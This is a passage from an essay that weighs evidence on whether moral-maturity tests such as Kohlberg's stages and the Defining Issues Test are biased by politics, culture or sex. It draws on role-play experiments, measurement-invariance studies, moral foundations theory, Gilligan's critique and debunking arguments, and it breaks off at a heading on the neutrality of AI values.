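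Differences between the samples may explain the failure better than the scale does. Fisher and Sweeney had tested third- and fourth-year students at public universities in the Midwest. The replication used first- and second-year students at private institutions in the Northeast, whose average P score was about 27, compared with 38 in Fisher and Sweeney's sample. These younger students may have been unable to recognise postconventional arguments, as the capacity account says, or they may not yet have learned which arguments liberals make and so had little idea how to play the part.

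### Why playing a radical might raise the score

Barnett, Evens and Rest argued in reply to Emler in 1995 that people role-playing a radical pick items that sound hostile to authority. Some of those items happen to be postconventional, so the P score rises without any higher-level reasoning.

The stories offer such a person many political cues. The original test includes the Vietnam War protest, and the Center for the Study of Ethical Development lists a story in the revised test about students demonstrating against American foreign policy. A respondent who looks for statements that challenge the university's authority will often choose one about rights or fair procedure. Paul might reach 45 this way without understanding any of the arguments.

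The anti-authority explanation is a good objection to the idea that role-players have shown they understand what they picked. It is weaker as a defence of the DIT. If pretended hostility to authority can earn postconventional points, so can real hostility, and radicals who take the test as themselves will benefit under ordinary instructions. Marx (2005) goes further in *Understanding The Relationship Between Moral Reasoning And Liberalism-Conservatism* and calls the explanation a theoretical dead end. It also doesn't obviously fit Fisher and Sweeney's 2001 experiment, whose instructions called for the highest level of moral judgement and gave conservatives no reason to sound rebellious.

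Emler's own explanation is that people usually make moral arguments in front of others, who use the arguments to work out what kind of person is speaking. Two colleagues might discuss the Heinz dilemma over lunch, one saying that a society can't let people pick which laws to obey, and the other that no property right is worth a life. Their friends may well guess how each votes. On this account, both colleagues know both arguments, and each uses the one that fits how she wants to be seen.

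Emler, Palmer-Canton and St James (1998) reported four studies testing aspects of the idea that people choose the form of moral reasoning that best expresses their political identity. Emler and Stace (1999) asked what principled and conventional reasoning convey to others about the speaker's politics and psychology. If listeners couldn't tell a speaker's politics from her moral arguments, those arguments would be a poor way to express her politics.

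The communication account is more persuasive about adults than about children. It explains how people choose between arguments they already understand, but not how they came to understand them, and some of the changes in moral reasoning between childhood and adulthood surely involve gains in understanding. The account could therefore be right about the political gap among adults, and Kohlberg could still be broadly right about how people first acquire the arguments.

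Thoma, Barnett and colleagues (1999), in *What does the DIT measure?*, accept that changing the instructions can change DIT scores, but deny that this is direct evidence about the test's validity. They have a point, because most people who take the DIT aren't pretending to be somebody else. Similarly, people can lie on a questionnaire about how much they drink, but it may still work well for everyone who answers honestly.

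That reply defends the DIT as a record of which considerations people sincerely put first, but not the stronger claim that low scorers can't see the force of the higher considerations. Supporters had cited people's failure to fake high scores as evidence for the stronger claim, so they can't treat successful faking as irrelevant to it. The word "maturity" also depends on that claim. If Paul sees what Nora sees and weighs it differently, calling him less mature requires a moral argument that his weighting is worse.

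### How much the experiments settle

Together, the experiments make it likely that some conservative students understand postconventional considerations better than their scores suggest. Emler's team, Markoulis, and Fisher and Sweeney all found evidence of this, in three countries, and the experiment with 221 students found it without using role-play. The failed replication is too weak to overturn these results, but it is a reason to doubt that the effect appears in every group of students.

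The experiments don't show how much of the gap comes from preference. A rise under new instructions could reflect both real understanding and guesses about what radicals or psychologists like to hear, and the P score doesn't separate the two. Some people also score low because they can't do better, as Hau found with schoolchildren. Researchers have tried to separate politics from development statistically, and Han (2023), in *Validating the behavioral Defining Issues Test across different genders*, checked a short version of the DIT for bias between political groups. These methods test different things from the experiments.

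Nearly all the participants were students, and four of the experiments used accounting students or students in accounting classes. Few were old enough to have held a political outlook for decades. A retired police officer or a Baptist deacon might be much better or much worse than a nineteen-year-old at explaining what the other side thinks. Wider samples are possible, and *Does moral reasoning represent sociomoral structure or political ideology?* examined how moral reasoning relates to political attitudes in a representative sample of 2,520 young people in the Netherlands. But unless researchers also vary the instructions, a survey like that can only add to the correlations.

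The role-play groups were also small. Even in Fisher and Sweeney's 1998 experiment, dividing 29 liberals between two roles left about 15 in each. If individual changes in P score have a standard deviation of 15 points, a researcher needs about 70 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an average change of 5 points. A study with three political groups and two roles would therefore need about 420 people.

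A larger experiment could also ask participants to explain, in their own words, why each consideration they picked while playing the role might matter. Scorers who don't know the participants' politics could then judge the explanations. If Paul can explain well why a rule should be acceptable to everyone it binds, his original score of 20 reflects what he puts first and is very little evidence of what he can understand.

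## Explaining the political gap: bias, development or different moral concerns

The role-play experiments suggest that many conservative students recognise arguments they don't normally put first, but don't show why these students rank other considerations higher. The DIT's defenders say that liberals' moral reasoning is, on average, more developed. Some critics say that the questions are biased against conservatives, and others that conservatives have moral concerns that the scoring doesn't credit. Each explanation could be true of some people.

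### Two churches in Minnesota

Narvaez and colleagues argued that moral judgement and political outlook are separate, and that each shapes people's opinions. To test this, they chose two congregations of about 300 members each in the same neighbourhood of Minnesota's Twin Cities. One was American Baptist and had a conservative reputation, and the other was United Church of Christ and had a liberal one. They sent questionnaires to 100 randomly chosen members of each, and 96 people gave complete and consistent answers.

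These people took the DIT, placed themselves on a five-point scale from liberal to conservative, and answered 15 questions about how literally they held Christian beliefs such as the virgin birth. The study used these measures to predict their scores on Irene Getz's civil liberties questionnaire, which covers abortion, euthanasia, free speech, gay rights and religion in schools.

| Average score | Baptist (50 people) | United Church of Christ (46 people) |
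|---|---|---|
| P score | 32.4 | 41.7 |
| Stage 4 score on the DIT | 28.0 | 21.4 |
| Political self-placement (5 = conservative) | 3.9 | 3.1 |
| Literal belief (15 to 75) | 71.9 | 51.6 |
| Support for civil liberties (40 to 200) | 128.4 | 149.7 |

Schooling can't explain the liberal church's higher P scores, because the Baptists had more of it.

Which church people attended accounted for 27 percent of the variance in their support for civil liberties. Their P scores, literal belief and political self-placement together accounted for 62 percent, and the best prediction from these three measures correlated at 0.79 with people's actual scores. The P score had a weight of 0.40, slightly more than literal belief and nearly twice as much as self-placement. When the researchers applied the same formula to 62 students at a public university, its predictions correlated at 0.77 with the students' actual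 scores. But when they recalculated the weights for the students, self-placement had the largest weight, at 0.52, and the P score's weight fell to 0.27.

Narvaez and colleagues suggest that moral development and ideology influence each other. Someone who has come to value social order may be drawn to a religion with clear rules and strong authorities. If that religion forbids questioning its authority, it may then keep her from reaching postconventional reasoning, which depends on open debate. The researchers deny that conservatives are simply liberals who stopped developing, and say that people also become conservative for reasons unrelated to fundamentalism.

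Narvaez and colleagues' results show that the P score doesn't merely duplicate what people say about their politics. The researchers say they assumed, based on earlier studies, that the score measures development, and their results don't show that it does.

The P score could also have had predictive weight because it captured political views that the other measures missed. A single question about being liberal or conservative is a crude measure of someone's politics. Suppose the P score, self-placement, literal belief and the civil liberties questionnaire all measured one liberal outlook and nothing else, each correlating with it at 0.7. If the first three were used to predict civil liberties scores, the P score would still have a weight of about 0.25. That is close to its actual weight among the students, though well below its weight in the churches.

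### Whether support for civil liberties is a neutral outcome

Getz built her questionnaire by testing 112 controversial statements on 101 people, some from an organisation known for defending civil liberties and the rest from a group known for defending them selectively. She kept the 30 statements on which the two groups differed most and added 10 platitudes that nearly everyone accepts.

This is a sensible way to measure agreement with civil libertarians, but not a neutral way to measure respect for rights. Someone who opposes abortion because she believes a fetus has a right to life also thinks she is defending a right, and arguably the most basic one. This objection applies less to other statements, such as a proposal for laws to regulate "religious cults that have come here from Asia". A conservative could easily see that singling out Asian religions is unfair.

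Like the earlier correlations, the link between P scores and support for civil liberties fits both the developmental account and Emler's. A better outcome measure would be a standard that both sides accept. The Dutch study *Does moral reasoning represent sociomoral structure or political ideology?* came closer to this by asking 210 university students to evaluate the 30 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The declaration protects free speech, but it also protects the family and mentions duties to the community, so it is less closely tied to one side of American politics.

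In *Political identification and the Defining Issues Test* (2008), H. Michael Crowson and Teresa DeBacker controlled for political and religious affiliations and views, and found that P scores still predicted people's judgements on social and moral issues, as Han reports in *Validating the behavioral Defining Issues Test* (2023). This is further evidence that the DIT doesn't simply record a party label. But, as in the church study, political differences that the controls missed could still explain part of the P score's predictive power.

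If liberals were more morally developed, other measures of moral ability should show it too. *Deconstructing the association between psychopathy and political* (2019) combined two samples of online workers, totaling 464 people, and found no appreciable link between political orientation and moral competency. This counts against the developmental explanation, although different tests may measure different abilities.

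### What tests for biased questions can detect

The charge of bias is easier to test when it concerns particular questions. Suppose, using invented figures, that a short version of the DIT has 24 questions, and a researcher finds 100 Democrats and 100 Republicans who each gave 12 postconventional answers. Because their totals match, she treats them as having the same underlying level and compares how the two groups answered each question.

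| Question | Democrats giving the postconventional answer | Republicans giving the postconventional answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 55 | 54 |
| B | 70 | 40 |

Question A works the same way for both parties. Question B shows differential item functioning, because people with the same total answer it differently depending on their party. A gap between the parties' average totals isn't enough to show differential item functioning. Democrats could average 14 postconventional answers and Republicans 10, even if every question worked the same way for Democrats and Republicans with equal totals.

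Tests of measurement invariance apply a similar idea to the whole questionnaire. The researcher fits a statistical model of how people's answers depend on their underlying level, and checks whether the same model suits every group. She first checks whether the questions cluster in the same way in each group, and then whether each question is as closely tied to the underlying level in one group as in another. Next she checks whether people at the same level are equally likely to give the postconventional answer, whichever group they belong to. If they aren't, she can't fairly compare the groups' averages. The strictest check is whether the answers also contain the same amount of random variation in each group.

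Han ran both kinds of test on the behavioral DIT, a short version with three stories and eight questions about each. For each question, respondents choose the most important of three reasons. The P score is the percentage of the 24 questions on which they choose the postconventional reason. He used data from more than 1,400 students at one public university in the southern United States, and compared them by political affiliation (Republican, Democrat, independent or other), gender and religion.

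The test passed even the strictest check of invariance. Some individual questions showed statistically significant differences between groups, but these differences were all below the usual thresholds for practical importance. Han concluded that neither the test nor any of its questions was significantly biased towards a particular group.

This is stronger than it may sound, because many psychological tests fail such checks. Brandt, He and Bender (2021), in *Registered Report*, examined scales for 28 psychological traits and attitudes in the United States and the Netherlands, and found that the scales didn't work quite the same way across the political spectrum. Correcting for this changed only a few of their conclusions about how liberals and conservatives differ. They also describe earlier research on open-minded thinking, in which religious people interpreted statements about revising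 one's beliefs very differently from other people. Rewording or removing those statements made religious people look much less closed-minded.

Han's result therefore counts against the idea that a few slanted questions produce the political gap on the short test. It may not carry over to the longer DIT, as he acknowledges. The short version leaves out the story about student protesters, which is among the most political in the original. His participants were also all students in one country, and party affiliation is a weak indicator of what someone believes.

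### Why these tests can't detect construct bias

The researcher in the example matched people by their total scores on the very test she was checking. If every question favours liberals by about the same amount, the totals will favour them too, and comparing people with equal totals won't reveal the bias.

Checks for biased questions can detect a slant that varies from question to question, but not one that all the questions share. Suppose a Democrat gives 10 postconventional answers because she understands them and 3 more, spread evenly over the stories, because she likes arguments that sound liberal. A Republican gives 13 because he understands all 13. The researcher treats the two as equals because their scores match, and people like them will answer each question in much the same way. No question will look biased, although the test has overrated the Democrat by 3.

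Such statistics also can't settle whether the test defines maturity correctly, which was the devout reader's complaint about Richard's scores. *To kill or not to kill*, a review of tests of moral decision-making, calls the DIT a possible gold standard but notes that, because the theory behind it is developmental, researchers may attribute any difference in scores to a difference in development. The test is then of little use for studying disagreements among morally mature people.

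Researchers can easily overlook this limit when they cite the results. *Perceived Stress and Society-Wide Moral Judgment*, a 2025 study that used the short DIT, cites such tests as confirming that the measure works consistently across political affiliations "without bias in its items". That describes the findings fairly, but they don't show that the DIT's idea of maturity is neutral.

### Measuring comprehension separately

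In his 2005 doctoral thesis at the University of Sydney, Benjamin Marx found a better way to separate development from preference. He set out seven possible explanations of the political gap and ran four studies to test them.

The DIT's fixed number of points might exaggerate the gap by forcing people to trade one consideration against another. To avoid this, Marx wrote an indirect measure that used ratings of how illegal and how immoral things are. Scores on it still correlated with politics, so the ranking format can't be the whole explanation.

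Another possible explanation was that conservatives reason less well about the DIT's stories because the stories concern liberal causes. To test this, Marx wrote a version with a conservative slant. (An invented example of such a story is one in which someone breaks a planning law to keep a village church open.) If the subject matter explained the gap, the gap should have shrunk or reversed on this version, but scores still correlated with politics. This counts against the explanation, though Marx noted a possible problem with the study's method.

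He then built a separate test of how well people understand moral arguments, and compared its results with people's politics and DIT scores. *Moral comprehension and what it might tell us about moral reasoning* (Marx, White and colleagues, 2007), the published version of this part of the work, reports that liberals understood the arguments slightly better than conservatives. But comprehension and political orientation mostly contributed to high P scores independently of each other. A liberal student therefore tends to have a higher P score than a conservative student who understands moral arguments equally well.

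In his thesis, Marx concluded that the DIT partly reflects development but overstates liberals' development. He thought liberals start to prefer postconventional arguments earlier in their development than conservatives do, and that this contributes more to the gap than any difference in understanding.

Marx's thesis is more informative than the church study, because people who dislike an argument can still show that they understand it, and both sides can check whether a paraphrase is accurate. It also supports part of Kohlberg's theory, since participants found stage 5 reasoning harder to understand than reasoning at stages 3 and 4, which we wouldn't expect if the stages were only political styles. But an argument that is harder to follow isn't necessarily a better guide to what to do. The participants were psychology students, so the relationship between understanding and preference may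 be different among older people or those with less schooling.

### Moral foundations theory

If many conservatives understand postconventional arguments, something else must lead them to rank other considerations higher. Moral foundations theory offers an explanation. The American psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed it in 2004, drawing on Shweder's three ethics. They held that evolution has prepared people everywhere to react to a few basic kinds of moral concern (five in the standard version of the theory), and that each culture develops them differently.

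| Foundation | What sets off the concern |
|---|---|
| Care | Someone is suffering |
| Fairness | Someone cheats or receives unequal treatment |
| Loyalty | Someone betrays a family, team or country |
| Authority | Someone defies a parent, a leader or a tradition |
| Sanctity | Someone does something degrading or impure |

In 2009 Jesse Graham, Haidt and Brian Nosek proposed that American liberals rely mainly on care and fairness, while conservatives weigh all five moral foundations more evenly. Much of the evidence comes from questionnaires that ask people how relevant various considerations are when they decide whether something is right or wrong. Haidt and other supporters of the theory call care and fairness the individualising foundations, because they protect individuals, and the other three the binding foundations, because they hold groups together.

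On this account, a conservative could care as much about fairness as a liberal and still get a lower P score. Suppose Nora rates care and fairness at 5 out of 5 and the three binding foundations at 1 each, while Paul rates all five at 5. If each divides 10 points in proportion to these ratings, Nora gives care and fairness 7.7 points and Paul gives them 4. Paul holds every concern at least as strongly as Nora does, but 6 of his points go to the binding foundations.

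The example simplifies the link between the theory and the DIT. The DIT doesn't measure which foundations people care about, and someone can reason about loyalty in a principled way, like the Chinese soldier who deserted because his father had no other protector. Marx also found a political difference on a measure without a fixed number of points, so competition for points can explain only part of the gap.

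The theory has had mixed support. Researchers have found broadly similar political differences on its questionnaire in South Korea, Sweden and New Zealand. But *Murky Morality* (Bidwell, 2020) reported a lack of evidence for the predicted pattern in an online dataset. An early analysis of sermons found that liberal clergy used more words about harm and fairness, while conservative clergy used more words about authority and purity. When Jeremy Frimer repeated and extended the language research in 2020, about 30 percent of the original results held up, and the differences were far smaller.

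It is also unclear whether moral concerns shape politics or politics shapes moral concerns. Peter Hatemi, Charles Crabtree and Kevin Smith (2019) followed the same people over time and found that their politics predicted their later moral foundations, but their moral foundations did not predict their later politics. If this is right, some conservatives may value authority because they are conservatives, and their moral concerns would not explain their politics. Those concerns might still be sincere, as many people learn their values from a group they belong to.

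### The objection from authoritarianism

Matthew Kugler, John Jost and Sharareh Noorbaloochi argued in 2014 that the binding foundations are not evidence of a broader conservative morality. They measured right-wing authoritarianism and social dominance orientation, two attitudes that political psychologists had studied for decades. *The Effects Of Authoritarianism On Moral Schema Development And Usage* (Luth, 2013) describes right-wing authoritarianism as combining conformity to convention, submission to authorities and aggression towards those who seem to threaten social norms. Social dominance orientation is a preference for hierarchy between groups.

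Kugler and his colleagues found that differences in authoritarianism statistically accounted for conservatives' greater concern with loyalty, authority and sanctity, known as the binding foundations. Liberals' greater concern with fairness and harm was associated with their weaker preference for hierarchy. People who scored high on the binding foundations also tended to be more hostile to other groups and more willing to support discrimination. The researchers therefore questioned whether psychologists should widen their idea of morality to include these concerns. If they are right, a scale that ranks the binding foundations low may be correctly identifying a moral fault.

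A defender of moral foundations theory can answer that the measures overlap. Authoritarianism scales and questionnaires about the authority foundation both include items on obedience and respect for tradition, so it is hardly surprising that one accounts for the other. The church study had a similar problem, since the DIT and Getz's questionnaire both concern rights. Finding that one measure statistically accounts for another also doesn't show which attitude came first, or whether both measures describe the same attitude.

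The link with hostility is more troubling because it concerns how people treat outsiders, but a concern can be dangerous and still be moral. Loyalty leads people to look after sick comrades as well as to exclude strangers, and a strong sense of fairness can turn into a demand for revenge. A critic who claims that loyalty has no moral worth would need to show that even its admirable forms have none.

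Submission to authority isn't unique to the right, either. Luth notes that Soviet citizens scored about the same as Americans on the right-wing authoritarianism scale during the Cold War, although the authorities they deferred to were communist. Lucian Conway and colleagues reported in 2023 that people who scored high on left-wing authoritarianism were more sensitive to threats and more rigid in their thinking. This held even when the researchers looked only at liberals.

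These findings suggest a more precise test. If authoritarianism explains the binding foundations, left-wing authoritarians should also care strongly about loyalty and obedience, at least towards their own side. The foundations should instead be strongest among conservatives who aren't authoritarian if conservatism explains them. Syed (2025) made suitable comparisons in *Two Concepts of Illiberty*, examining how left-wing authoritarianism, right-wing authoritarianism and libertarianism each relate to morality, and dividing libertarianism into support for economic liberty and for freedom of lifestyle. This is more useful than a single left-right scale, on which a libertarian who wants low taxes and legal drugs has no obvious place.

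### Deciding which concerns are moral

Even a perfect version of that test wouldn't settle whether loyalty, authority and sanctity belong in a measure of moral maturity. Even if researchers proved that concern for authority and authoritarianism are the same attitude, Haidt could still conclude that other psychologists had mistaken authoritarians' moral outlook for a defect, while Kugler and his colleagues could conclude that Haidt had made the opposite mistake.

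Kohlberg and Haidt differ because they start from different ideas of morality. Kohlberg equated mature morality with justice. He thought loyalty to a family or a church deserves moral weight only so far as a just principle supports it. Haidt defines moral systems by their function, which is to restrain selfishness and make cooperation possible. Respect for flags and elders can serve that function, as can food taboos, so all of these can be part of a morality.

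Neither definition is a neutral starting point for a ranking. If morality is justice by definition, someone who gives great weight to tradition for its own sake can't be morally mature, however carefully she has thought about it, and no study of conservatives could show otherwise. Haidt's definition is so broad that it counts a criminal gang's code as a morality, because the code restrains members' selfishness and makes them cooperate. That may be useful to a psychologist describing gangs, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether a gang's values are good.

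Evidence still matters to parts of the argument. People often defend authority by saying communities fall apart without it, and researchers can check whether that is true. They can also ask whether someone who values obedience would refuse an order to harm an innocent person. If so, the dispute is about how much weight authority deserves, as it was with Paul.

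## Deciding whether a skewed ranking is also a mistaken one

A maturity ranking can be right even if high scores go with a Western city upbringing, a long education or liberal politics. Critics often argue from this pattern that the ranking must be wrong, but high scores on many good tests go with the same things.

Suppose 10 in every 1,000 people have a disease, and a test detects all 10 but also gives a false alarm for 50 healthy people. Many people without training in statistics guess that someone who tests positive is almost certain to be ill, but the chance is 10 in 60, or one in six. A quiz made up of such questions would put graduates far ahead of people who left school at twelve. But anyone can check the answers without relying on the graduates, by following up the 60 people who tested positive and counting how many are ill.

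A critic therefore has to show that the ranking is mistaken as well as skewed. People can check a statistical judgment by counting the patients, but it is an open question whether moral reasoning has a comparable check.

### Gilligan's charge of sex bias

A ranking can also be mistaken without any skew in its scores. *In a Different Voice* (1982), by the American psychologist Carol Gilligan, argued that Kohlberg's scale was biased against women. She thought men tend to think about morality in terms of rights and fairness, and women in terms of care for the people around them. Kohlberg had built his stages from interviews with boys, and Gilligan thought his scoring placed principled concern for others too low, mostly at stage 3.

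Gilligan claimed both that women score lower and that the scale leaves out something important. Walker (1984), in *Sex Differences in the Development of Moral Reasoning*, tested the claim about scores by reviewing studies that had used Kohlberg's interview with both sexes.

| Age group | Samples | Samples with a reported sex difference | Who scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Childhood and early adolescence | 41 | 6 | Girls in five; the statistics in the sixth didn't support its claim |
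| Late adolescence and youth | 46 | 10 | Mostly males |
| Adulthood | 21 | 4 | Men in all four |

Only 8 of the 108 samples clearly favoured males. When Walker combined all the results, males had a slight advantage that could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.23). Several of the studies that favoured men had compared men in professional careers with women who were mostly housewives.

Most of the researchers who found a difference had also used early versions of Kohlberg's scoring manual. When one of them, Constance Holstein, rescored her interviews with a later version, the women's most common stage rose from 3 to 4, the same as the men's. Gilligan may therefore have been right about the early manuals.

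The DIT shows an even smaller gap between the sexes. *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach to Morality Research* (Rest, Narvaez and colleagues, 2000) cites a 1986 review by Stephen Thoma, who found that sex accounts for less than half of one percent of the variance in scores. Education was 250 times more powerful as a predictor.

Baumrind (1986), in *Sex Differences in Moral Reasoning*, objected that Walker had used a statistical test that easily misses differences and had included children in a dispute about adults. She had interviewed 303 well-educated parents in the San Francisco Bay Area. At their best, 28 percent of the fathers reached stage 6, compared with 16 percent of the mothers. The overall sex difference was no longer significant after she adjusted for education, but she thought the adjustment hid the real problem, that Kohlberg's scores depend on schooling and status at all. Her complaint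 is fair, though it supports the charge of elitism more than a separate charge of sex bias.

Gilligan's other claim, about what the scale leaves out, has held up much better. Equal scores can't refute it, because men and women who reason equally well about justice will get the same average on a scale that ignores care. Even some of her critics accepted the premise it depends on. In *Two Moralities?*, Nunner-Winkler (1984) denied that care is a rival ethic. She thought it consists largely of what Kant called imperfect duties, such as charity, which don't specify whom to help or how much. Rights correspond to perfect duties, such as not killing. But she also said no one would deny that both kinds of duty are part of "one morality". If so, a scale that covers only justice leaves out part of morality.

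Rest and colleagues reply that Kohlberg acknowledged the limited scope of his theory, so pointing out what it omits is a weak criticism. This reply is reasonable if the scores are presented as measuring reasoning about justice, but not if they are presented as measuring moral maturity.

A scale that omits care underrates anyone whose strength is caring well, whether a woman or a man. Jaffee and Hyde, in *Gender Differences in Moral Orientation*, combined the research on how much each sex uses care and justice reasoning and found small differences. Women used more care reasoning (an effect size of 0.28), and men used more justice reasoning (0.19). If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.28 means that a randomly chosen woman would use more care reasoning than a randomly chosen man about 58 percent of the time.

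Gilligan proposed her own levels of maturity in care to replace Kohlberg's scale, based on interviews with 29 women who were considering an abortion. The levels run from looking after oneself, through caring for others to win their approval, to a balance between the two. Broughton, in *Women's Rationality*, complained that she credited women for expressing caring values without checking whether they acted on them, which made development close to "learning to talk in a certain way". He also thought her top level sounded like the speech of the new middle class, which amounts to the charge of elitism.

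### The debunking argument

A stronger version of the three charges starts with the people who made the ranking rather than with the scores. Philosophers call this a debunking argument, because it challenges a belief by explaining how people came to hold it. *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) gives an example inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce, in which you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia and then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The discovery doesn't show that your belief is false, and one species does grow wild in north-western Australia. But it takes away your justification, because the pill would have produced the belief whether or not it was true.

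Applied to a maturity ranking, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The makers put an outlook like their own at the top because of their culture, education and politics.
2. Those influences would have led them to do this whether or not the outlook was really the best.
3. Anyone who learns this about one of their beliefs should lose confidence in it, unless they have independent support for it.
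4. So, without independent support, the makers should lose confidence that the top of their ranking is the best outlook.

There is good evidence that the people who made these rankings drew on people like themselves. Baumrind quotes Kohlberg and two colleagues as saying that he defined stage 6 from the writings of "a small elite sample" with formal training in philosophy and a commitment to moral leadership. Rest and colleagues list "higher is better" among the core assumptions they share with Kohlberg. They also say that the gulf between conventional and postconventional thinking divides people over abortion, gay rights and religion in public schools. Few people who design moral tests are likely to be neutral on all these issues.

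It is harder to show the second premise, that the makers would have reached the same result whatever the truth was, because they did change their minds about some things. Kohlberg dropped stage 6 from his scoring manual because nobody in his long-term study had reached it, but Baumrind points out that he kept it as the ideal that gives the other stages their direction. The evidence changed how he scored people but not his idea of the highest stage, which is roughly what we would expect if the premise were true. Rest and colleagues went further and widened the top level to admit most modern schools of moral philosophy, after seeing that philosophers couldn't agree on a single fundamental principle. This counts against the premise, though the people who persuaded them were also academics.

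The obvious reply is that every moral view has a social origin. Someone who believes that all cultures deserve equal respect may well have learned it at university. If a social origin is enough to discredit a belief, it discredits the critic's own belief too. Dale and Saad distinguish global debunking arguments, which target every belief of some kind, from local ones, which target only a few. They say that when an argument would overturn much of what we believe, it may be more reasonable to reject the argument.

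A critic can avoid this problem by questioning only beliefs that depend heavily on where a person grew up. People in Bhubaneswar and Hyde Park both condemned breaking promises, so someone from either place would probably have held that belief if she had grown up in the other. Her view on whether a widow may eat fish depends much more on upbringing. If she can't point to anything that people in the other place have overlooked, she has some reason to be less sure of that view. The view that individual rights rank above sacred duty looks more like the belief about widows than the one about promises. The critic has to apply the same test to her own views, but she can do that without giving up all of them.

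Even if the debunking argument succeeds, it only removes a reason for ranking Nora above Paul. It doesn't show that they are equally mature, or how large the makers' mistake is. Dale and Saad distinguish badly wrong values from values that are slightly off because they contain some parochial ideas, and think an AI system that followed the second kind might still behave tolerably.

Someone who took the pill could recover her justification by looking up baobabs in a botany book. Defenders of maturity rankings need a similar independent standard to show which end of the scale is the top. Successful prediction isn't enough. P scores help to predict people's views on civil liberties, but they would predict those views equally well if you turned the scale upside down by subtracting every score from 100.

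### Whether higher stages solve more problems

Kohlberg argued that each stage solves problems that the stage below it can't. At stage 3, for example, people go by loyalty to their own circle. *Hierarchical Structure of Moral Stages Assessed by a Sorting Task* (Boom, Brugman and van der Heijden, 2001) describes how someone might outgrow this by realising that everybody else is probably doing the same. The laws of stage 4 can settle a dispute between strangers when loyalty to their different circles can't. A devout villager could accept that this is a real advantage.

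The circularity comes from the choice of problem. Rest and colleagues rank their three levels by how well they answer the question of how to organise cooperation among people who aren't relatives or friends. Someone who asks instead how to be a good brother, or how to live as God wants, may get a different order. To show that postconventional reasoning is best overall, a defender would first have to show that cooperation among strangers is the most important moral problem, and people at different stages may disagree about that.

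### What people do when they sort the stages themselves

Boom and colleagues had people who hadn't designed the scale do the ranking. They gave 553 Dutch university students and 196 Russian high school students nine statements adapted from Kohlberg's scoring manual, ranging from stage 1 to stage 5 with half-stages in between. The students sorted the statements from "simplistic" to "wise", then did the same with two more sets.

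All nine statements in a set supported the same decision, so nobody could sort them by whether they agreed with the decision. The researchers also kept the statements roughly similar in length and found no significant link between a statement's stage and its sentence complexity.

On average, the students' order followed Kohlberg's, and no other order clearly fitted better. University students distinguished the full stages up to stage 4 and high school students up to stage 3, but neither group reliably ranked one stage over another above that. Students who scored higher on a separate test of moral reasoning also came closer to Kohlberg's order. The average correlation with his order was 0.33 for students who scored between stages 2 and 3, and about 0.63 for those between stages 3 and 4.

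Individuals varied a great deal. Only 2 of the 749 students gave the same order for all three sets, but this isn't very surprising because nine statements can be ordered in 362,880 ways.

The researchers had predicted that people would easily order the statements below their own stage and struggle with those above it. A defender of the ranking can say that this asymmetry gives the scale a direction. Someone who has mastered long division can see where a beginner went wrong, but the beginner can't judge the more skilled person's work. If moral stages are like this, people at higher stages can see faults that people at lower stages can't.

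This is fairly good evidence for the lower and middle stages, because it comes from ordinary students in two countries. But it is weakest at the top of the scale, where the charges are strongest. The university students didn't rank stage 5 significantly above stage 4, and Boom and colleagues say they can't completely rule out Emler's view that the difference between them is political.

A defender might answer that more mature people would have separated the top stages. But she would need a way to identify those people, and the test that Boom and colleagues used comes from the same tradition as Kohlberg's stages. Boom and colleagues reply that they found a similar pattern when they compared samples by age and education. That comparison doesn't rely on the test, but it won't reassure critics who suspect that the scale measures schooling.

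People may also show the same one-way pattern in any subject they learn step by step. Final-year seminary students could probably sort nine arguments about divine grace from naive to subtle, while new students could pick out only the crudest. An atheist could accept that result and still think all nine arguments are bad.

### Mill's judges who know both sides

John Stuart Mill faced a similar problem in *Utilitarianism* (1861), where he claimed that some pleasures are better in kind than others. He proposed comparing two pleasures by asking people who have experienced both. If all or almost all of them prefer one, it is the better pleasure. Mill thought that if a fool disagrees with Socrates, it is because the fool knows only one side of the question.

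The same argument seems to favour the higher stages. According to Kohlberg, people at stage 5 have already been through stage 4, so they know both stages and have chosen stage 5, whereas people at stage 4 know only one of the two.

Mill noticed that some people who have enjoyed the higher pleasures later give them up for lower ones. He thought they had already lost the capacity for the higher kind. This may be true of some of them, but if choosing a lower pleasure disqualifies someone as a judge, the remaining judges will always favor the higher one. The maturity ranking has the same problem if its defenders assume that anyone who prefers stage 4 to stage 5 hasn't really understood stage 5.

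Someone can also pass through an outlook without knowing it at its best. A woman who left her church at seventeen knows what it is like to believe as a teenager, but she may know very little about the faith of a seventy-year-old nun.

A fairer method would choose the judges by a test that both sides accept, such as whether they can explain each argument to the satisfaction of people who hold it. The judges would probably agree about the lowest stages, since few adults who understand both loyalty and fear of punishment think fear is the better moral guide. They might disagree about the highest stages, since the liberals and conservatives in Marx's research tended to rank considerations differently even when they understood moral arguments equally well.

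Mill said the majority should decide when competent judges disagree. But the majority might judge differently in Berkeley than in Bhubaneswar, so a researcher could determine the result by choosing where to find judges.

### People's own sense of having grown

People who move in opposite directions can each feel that their values have matured, so the feeling alone doesn't show that their present values are better. David Horowitz, who helped edit a magazine of the American New Left around 1970, later became a conservative, while David Brock, a conservative journalist in the 1990s, later became a liberal. In their memoirs, *Radical Son* (1997) and *Blinded by the Right* (2002), each describes seeing through his former politics.

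If a sense of growth shows that the new outlook is better, then Brock's move to liberalism shows that liberalism is better than conservatism, and Horowitz's move to conservatism shows the opposite. A defender of a ranking with liberals at the top could say that Brock grew and Horowitz slipped back, but she would then be using the ranking to decide whose experience counts as support for it.

Kohlberg's research ran into a related difficulty. Boom and colleagues recount that Kohlberg at first explained an unexpected dip in the developmental pattern by adding a transitional, relativistic "stage 4½". He and his colleagues later revised the whole scoring manual and said the extra stage was no longer needed. They may have been right, but people who turn to relativism often feel that they have seen through the morality they grew up with, and the manual determines whether they count as moving forward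 or back.

A sense of growth can mislead people even when they all change in the same direction. Gilligan described women at her highest level of care as taking control of their lives and feeling adult. Puka, in *The Liberation of Caring*, suggested that her levels are mainly ways of coping with sexism. On his reading, a woman at the top has found a better balance between her own needs and other people's, but she may also now see a service that men still expect of her as her own free choice. Puka agreed that coping in this way is better than not coping, but his point was that women could feel they had matured while still accepting part of an unfair arrangement.

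Reports of growth are more useful when they identify a particular mistake. Suppose a woman says she stopped hitting her children because she learned that it made them behave worse. Friends who still hit theirs can check this against the evidence, which they couldn't do if she said only that she had become wiser.

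## Weighing the reply that no choice of AI values is neutral

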